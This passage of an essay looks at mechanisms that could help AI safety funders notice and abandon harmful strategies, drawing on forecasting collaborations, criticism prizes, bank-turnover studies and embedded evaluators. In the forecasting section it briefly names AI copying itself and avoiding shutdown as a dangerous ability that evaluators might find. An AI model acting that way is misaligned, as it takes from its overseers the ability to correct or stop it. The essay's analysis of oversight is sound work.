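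The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent by the end. The sceptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's final odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. A sceptic would need nearly eight independent signs of danger, each doubling the odds as in the example of Ana and Ben, to reach the worried group's estimate.

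Some of the small change in estimates had nothing to do with the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered theirs credited the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also doubted that long chains of theoretical argument were much use for forecasting.

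The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between their forecasts.

Sceptics typically said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was at least close to such a demonstration, so the institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people again. If the sceptics' views have hardly changed, people's promises to change their minds in response to future evidence deserve less trust.

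Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume a trusted peer who changed their mind had learned something important. If so, one respected researcher who publicly gave up a strategy might persuade more people than a good study would.

This collaboration was about how dangerous AI is. A dispute about whether one strategy backfired is narrower and might be easier to settle, but other adversarial collaborations suggest keeping expectations modest. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a better idea of when each side was right. One said that people "don't seem to change their minds much.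 They just open them a little wider." Nobody who had dropped out of a collaboration replied, so the typical experience may be worse.

The most useful result of a collaboration on a disputed safety strategy could be a test that both sides accept. Supporters and critics of placing researchers in AI companies might never agree whether it does harm, but they could agree on what to measure, and a funder could use that measure in a kill criterion.

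### Prizes for criticism

A funder can also pay outsiders to find its mistakes. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on published estimates of how much good each dollar does, did this in 2022 with its Change Our Mind Contest. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes because it thought so highly of the top entries.

The contest was inspired by an earlier critique from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, about treating people for parasitic worms in the hope that they will earn more later. According to the institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, allowing for a decline in the benefits over time made the total economic benefit 60 percent smaller than in GiveWell's model. That would put nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended below its bar for funding. GiveWell paid the institute $20,000 and wrote that the feedback was "likely to change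 some of our funding recommendations". Few funders concede that much to a critic, although this was a prediction and did not show that GiveWell had moved any money.

Open Philanthropy tried something similar for AI, with a contest to find new considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It received 135 submissions. Six entries won between $25,000 and $50,000 each, and $225,000 in total, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 prize.

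Most of the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. One reader of the announcement feared that Open Philanthropy was starting to see the problem as less urgent, and another asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. Schukraft, who announced the results, wrote that he wouldn't interpret the winners "as collectively moving our views a ton".

There is no sign that the contest changed any grants, and Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety grew rapidly in the following years. The judges may have ignored good objections, or may have considered them carefully and rightly rejected them. The $300,000 in prizes was less than 0.2% of what the organisation committed to AI safety in 2024, so the contest would have been good value even if it had improved only one large grant.

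GiveWell's critics had an easier task because they could replace one number in a published model and work out which charities would no longer qualify. An essay about when transformative AI will arrive bears only indirectly on any particular grant. Neither contest asked whether the funder's own grants had done harm.

Coefficient Giving could hold a contest asking which of its AI grants most probably raised the risk of catastrophe. The judges should be people who did not make those grants, and the organisation could promise to report after six months what it had changed. Anonymous entries would help, because the people who know most about a grant's effects often depend on the funder, but someone with confidential evidence from inside an AI company still might not be able to enter.

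### New managers and bad loans

Bankers face a version of the same problem. When a borrower stops looking reliable, the bank can set aside money for the expected loss, called a provision, and may eventually write the loan off. Both steps embarrass the executive who approved the loan.

Barry Staw, who ran the 1976 experiment on business students, later looked for the same behaviour in banks. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover. This suggests that newcomers admitted losses their predecessors had not, rather than that bad loans simply drove the executives out. The study can't rule out that some boards replaced their executives because they already wanted somebody to clean up the books.

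Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this difficulty by studying 79 handovers at India's government-owned banks, where chief executives must retire at 60 however well the bank is doing. In the first quarter under a new chief, provisions rose by 8.5 percent relative to income, and most of the increase reflected loans that later went bad.

The newcomers also made about 7 percent fewer loans by volume during the year of the handover, and the banks' share prices fell by 1.7 percent, after allowing for normal movements, around the new chief's first results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chiefs were mainly protecting themselves. The chiefs could not yet tell which of their predecessor's loans were dangerous, so they became cautious about lending in general. A new director of an AI safety fund might likewise drop a useful strategy because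 nobody would blame them for dropping it.

Just expecting a successor can make people more honest. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a bank in Argentina whose rules recommended that loan officers hand over each business customer after about three years. Every month the officers rated how risky each customer was. During an officer's first two years with a customer, the ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, customers with the second-safest rating were no more likely to default than those with the safest. By the end of the third year, with a handover close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

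The officers had a good reason to be honest at that point. An officer who downgraded a customer in the third year ended up managing about 15 percent fewer firms. But if a successor exposed the bad news, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. The successor could report bad news in the first six months without penalty.

A handover works less well when it depends on someone admitting a problem. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending decisions. But some lenders avoided the intervention by not downgrading a risky borrower, and then committed more to that borrower. Fixing the handover date in advance, as the Argentine bank did, would be safer.

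*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, a study by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon in a working organisation outside banking, also found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

### What a funder could copy from a bank

| At a bank | At an AI safety funder |
|---|---|
| A loan | A line of grants that all depend on one strategy |
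| A monthly risk rating | The grantmaker's yearly estimate of the chance that the strategy does harm |
| A provision | Part of next year's budget, held back until the doubts are resolved |
| A write-off | A public statement that the strategy failed or did harm |
| A handover after three years | Another grantmaker takes over on a date fixed in advance |
| A default | Nothing comparable |

The last row shows the main weakness. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, so a successor can show that a predecessor's rating was wrong. A grantmaker's successor can usually offer only a different opinion about whether a strategy raised the risk of catastrophe, which is much less threatening to the original grantmaker. The successor can still check some facts, such as whether companies used the research in products or whether a grantee did what it had promised.

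Coefficient Giving could have used its new 2025 leadership team for such a review. The Argentine results suggest doing this within the first few months, before newcomers begin to share responsibility and bad news starts to reflect on them too.

Finding newcomers could be hard. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and that many are junior. Its funding totals contradict each other, so its numbers may be unreliable. But the field is certainly small, so a replacement may be a friend of the grantees or have trained with them. But handovers may help most with junior staff. In Argentina, the prospect of a handover made no difference to the oldest quarter of loan officers, whose reputations were already secure.

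### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Outsiders often can't judge a strategy because the evidence is internal to a company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

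OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Goodfire, and the safety research groups Apollo Research and Transluce. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

A company has legitimate secrets. For example, a report that explained how to train its next model would help competitors. But evidence that its safety team had mostly improved its products might also count as confidential. Delays also matter, because a report is much less useful once the company has released the model's successor.

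Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR needs the company's agreement. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, published before these arrangements, warned that an evaluator could lose future access if its findings were critical. That could still happen, although expelling an evaluator after a bad report would now attract more attention.

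The same article provides some evidence that evaluators with conflicts of interest do not always give favourable ratings. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. It nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranked first.

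Embedded evaluators can report that a company's model is dangerous or that its safeguards are weak, but it is not their job to judge whether the AI safety community made the world more dangerous by supporting the company. METR would also be an awkward judge of some strategies, since it helped develop the idea behind responsible scaling policies and recruits from the community.

Its staff could still collect evidence for someone else to judge. If the companies agreed, that could include the evidence required under the draft rule for placing researchers in companies.

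### Saying in advance what a choice depends on

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo proposes that leaders who make complicated decisions publicly state the beliefs those decisions rest on. If events later disprove a belief, he wants them to admit it or say clearly that their choice now rests on something else. He prefers individuals to do this because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

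Ngo applies the rule to himself. He thinks research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity, and he expects readers to notice if he stops following this standard. But the standard has no date or measure, and people could argue for years about who has integrity. It would be much easier to hold a safety researcher to a written commitment such as "I will leave this company if our objections have not delayed a release by December 2027."

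He also suggests being as suspicious of claims about marginal impact as of a fund manager who admits that the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. He thinks people should instead assume that they are choosing for many others as well. The five imaginary investors in a new AI company would then all refuse to invest, because their investments together did more harm than their donations did good.

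A commenter on one of Ngo's earlier posts objected that people can choose convenient principles as easily as convenient predictions. One person may think honesty forbids only lying, another that it requires volunteering every important fact, and each can feel honest while doing what suits them. Another commenter replied that a community's rules become hard to change once everyone knows them. Evidence about consequences, by contrast, changes all the time, so a self-serving change of mind can pass for a response to new facts.

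That reply is convincing for old, widely shared rules, but less so for a principle that a leader has just written down. Executives who set their own stopping rules for a new product mostly found reasons to continue, and nobody has tested whether publishing the rules would have restrained them. Leaders also have little incentive to publish clear statements, since these give critics something to quote. Funders could change this by asking for such statements in grant applications, though companies that do not need grants could ignore the request.

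### More funders, paid exits and regular retrospectives

Having more funders would make it safer to criticise the largest one, but it would also make a harmful strategy harder to end. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that Coefficient Giving declined to fund, describing the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". It also reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood had savings to live on, but an organisation without savings could hardly risk offending its main funder.

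Paying people to leave would help those who expect to lose their income if they admit that their work does harm. Paying 50 researchers $200,000 each for a year would cost $10 million, about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. The closest evidence is Simonson and Staw's experiment, in which people were less likely to stick with a failing choice when failure threatened them less. The money would matter less to somebody with millions of dollars in company shares.

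A retrospective is a published review of what a group decided and why. Since judging people on results made escalation worse in the same experiment, a good retrospective would examine what the group knew at the time and how it used that knowledge. Ngo complains that almost none of the field's most influential people have written one, and names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky among them. If every large programme published one every two years, writing one would no longer look like an admission of failure.

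### Which mechanisms have the best evidence

The table ranks the mechanisms by how strongly the evidence suggests they change decisions. Most of that evidence comes from other fields, so the ranking is a judgment and could easily change.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Obstacle it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New decision-makers on a fixed date | Bank records from three countries | Reluctance to admit one's own mistake | Newcomers also cut useful work |
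| 2. Sincere dissenters with a formal role | Several laboratory experiments, one of them on escalation | One-sided thinking among people who agree | The group listens and carries on |
| 3. Retrospectives that judge reasoning | One related laboratory experiment | Fear of blame for a bad outcome | Leaders write a defence instead |
| 4. Paid exits | One related laboratory experiment | Fear of losing an income | Companies can pay far more |
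| 5. Prizes for criticism | GiveWell expected to change some recommendations, but no AI grants are known to have changed | Lack of reward for critics | The questions are too far from any grant |
| 6. Embedded evaluators | Too new to judge | Secrecy | They judge companies, with the companies' consent |
| 7. More funders | Simple calculations and grantees' accounts | Fear of offending one funder | Others keep a harmful strategy alive |
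| 8. Publicly stated beliefs | None yet | Reasons that change after the event | People choose convenient principles |
| 9. Adversarial collaboration | A direct test on AI risk, in which estimates hardly moved | Misunderstanding between the two sides | They understand each other and still disagree |

Adversarial collaboration is the only mechanism here that researchers have tested on beliefs about AI risk, but it comes last because the results were discouraging. It may still be worth using to design the measures the other mechanisms need.

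A large funder could improve on this evidence fairly cheaply. For two years, Coefficient Giving could randomly assign half of its AI safety grant renewals to grantmakers who had no part in the original decisions. If the newcomers renewed far fewer grants, responsibility for the first decision was probably affecting the second. The funder would learn this without knowing which strategies do harm, though the example of the Indian banks suggests that some of the difference could come from newcomers protecting themselves. A third group, who did not know who had made each decision, could review a sample of the cases on which the first two groups were most likely to differ.
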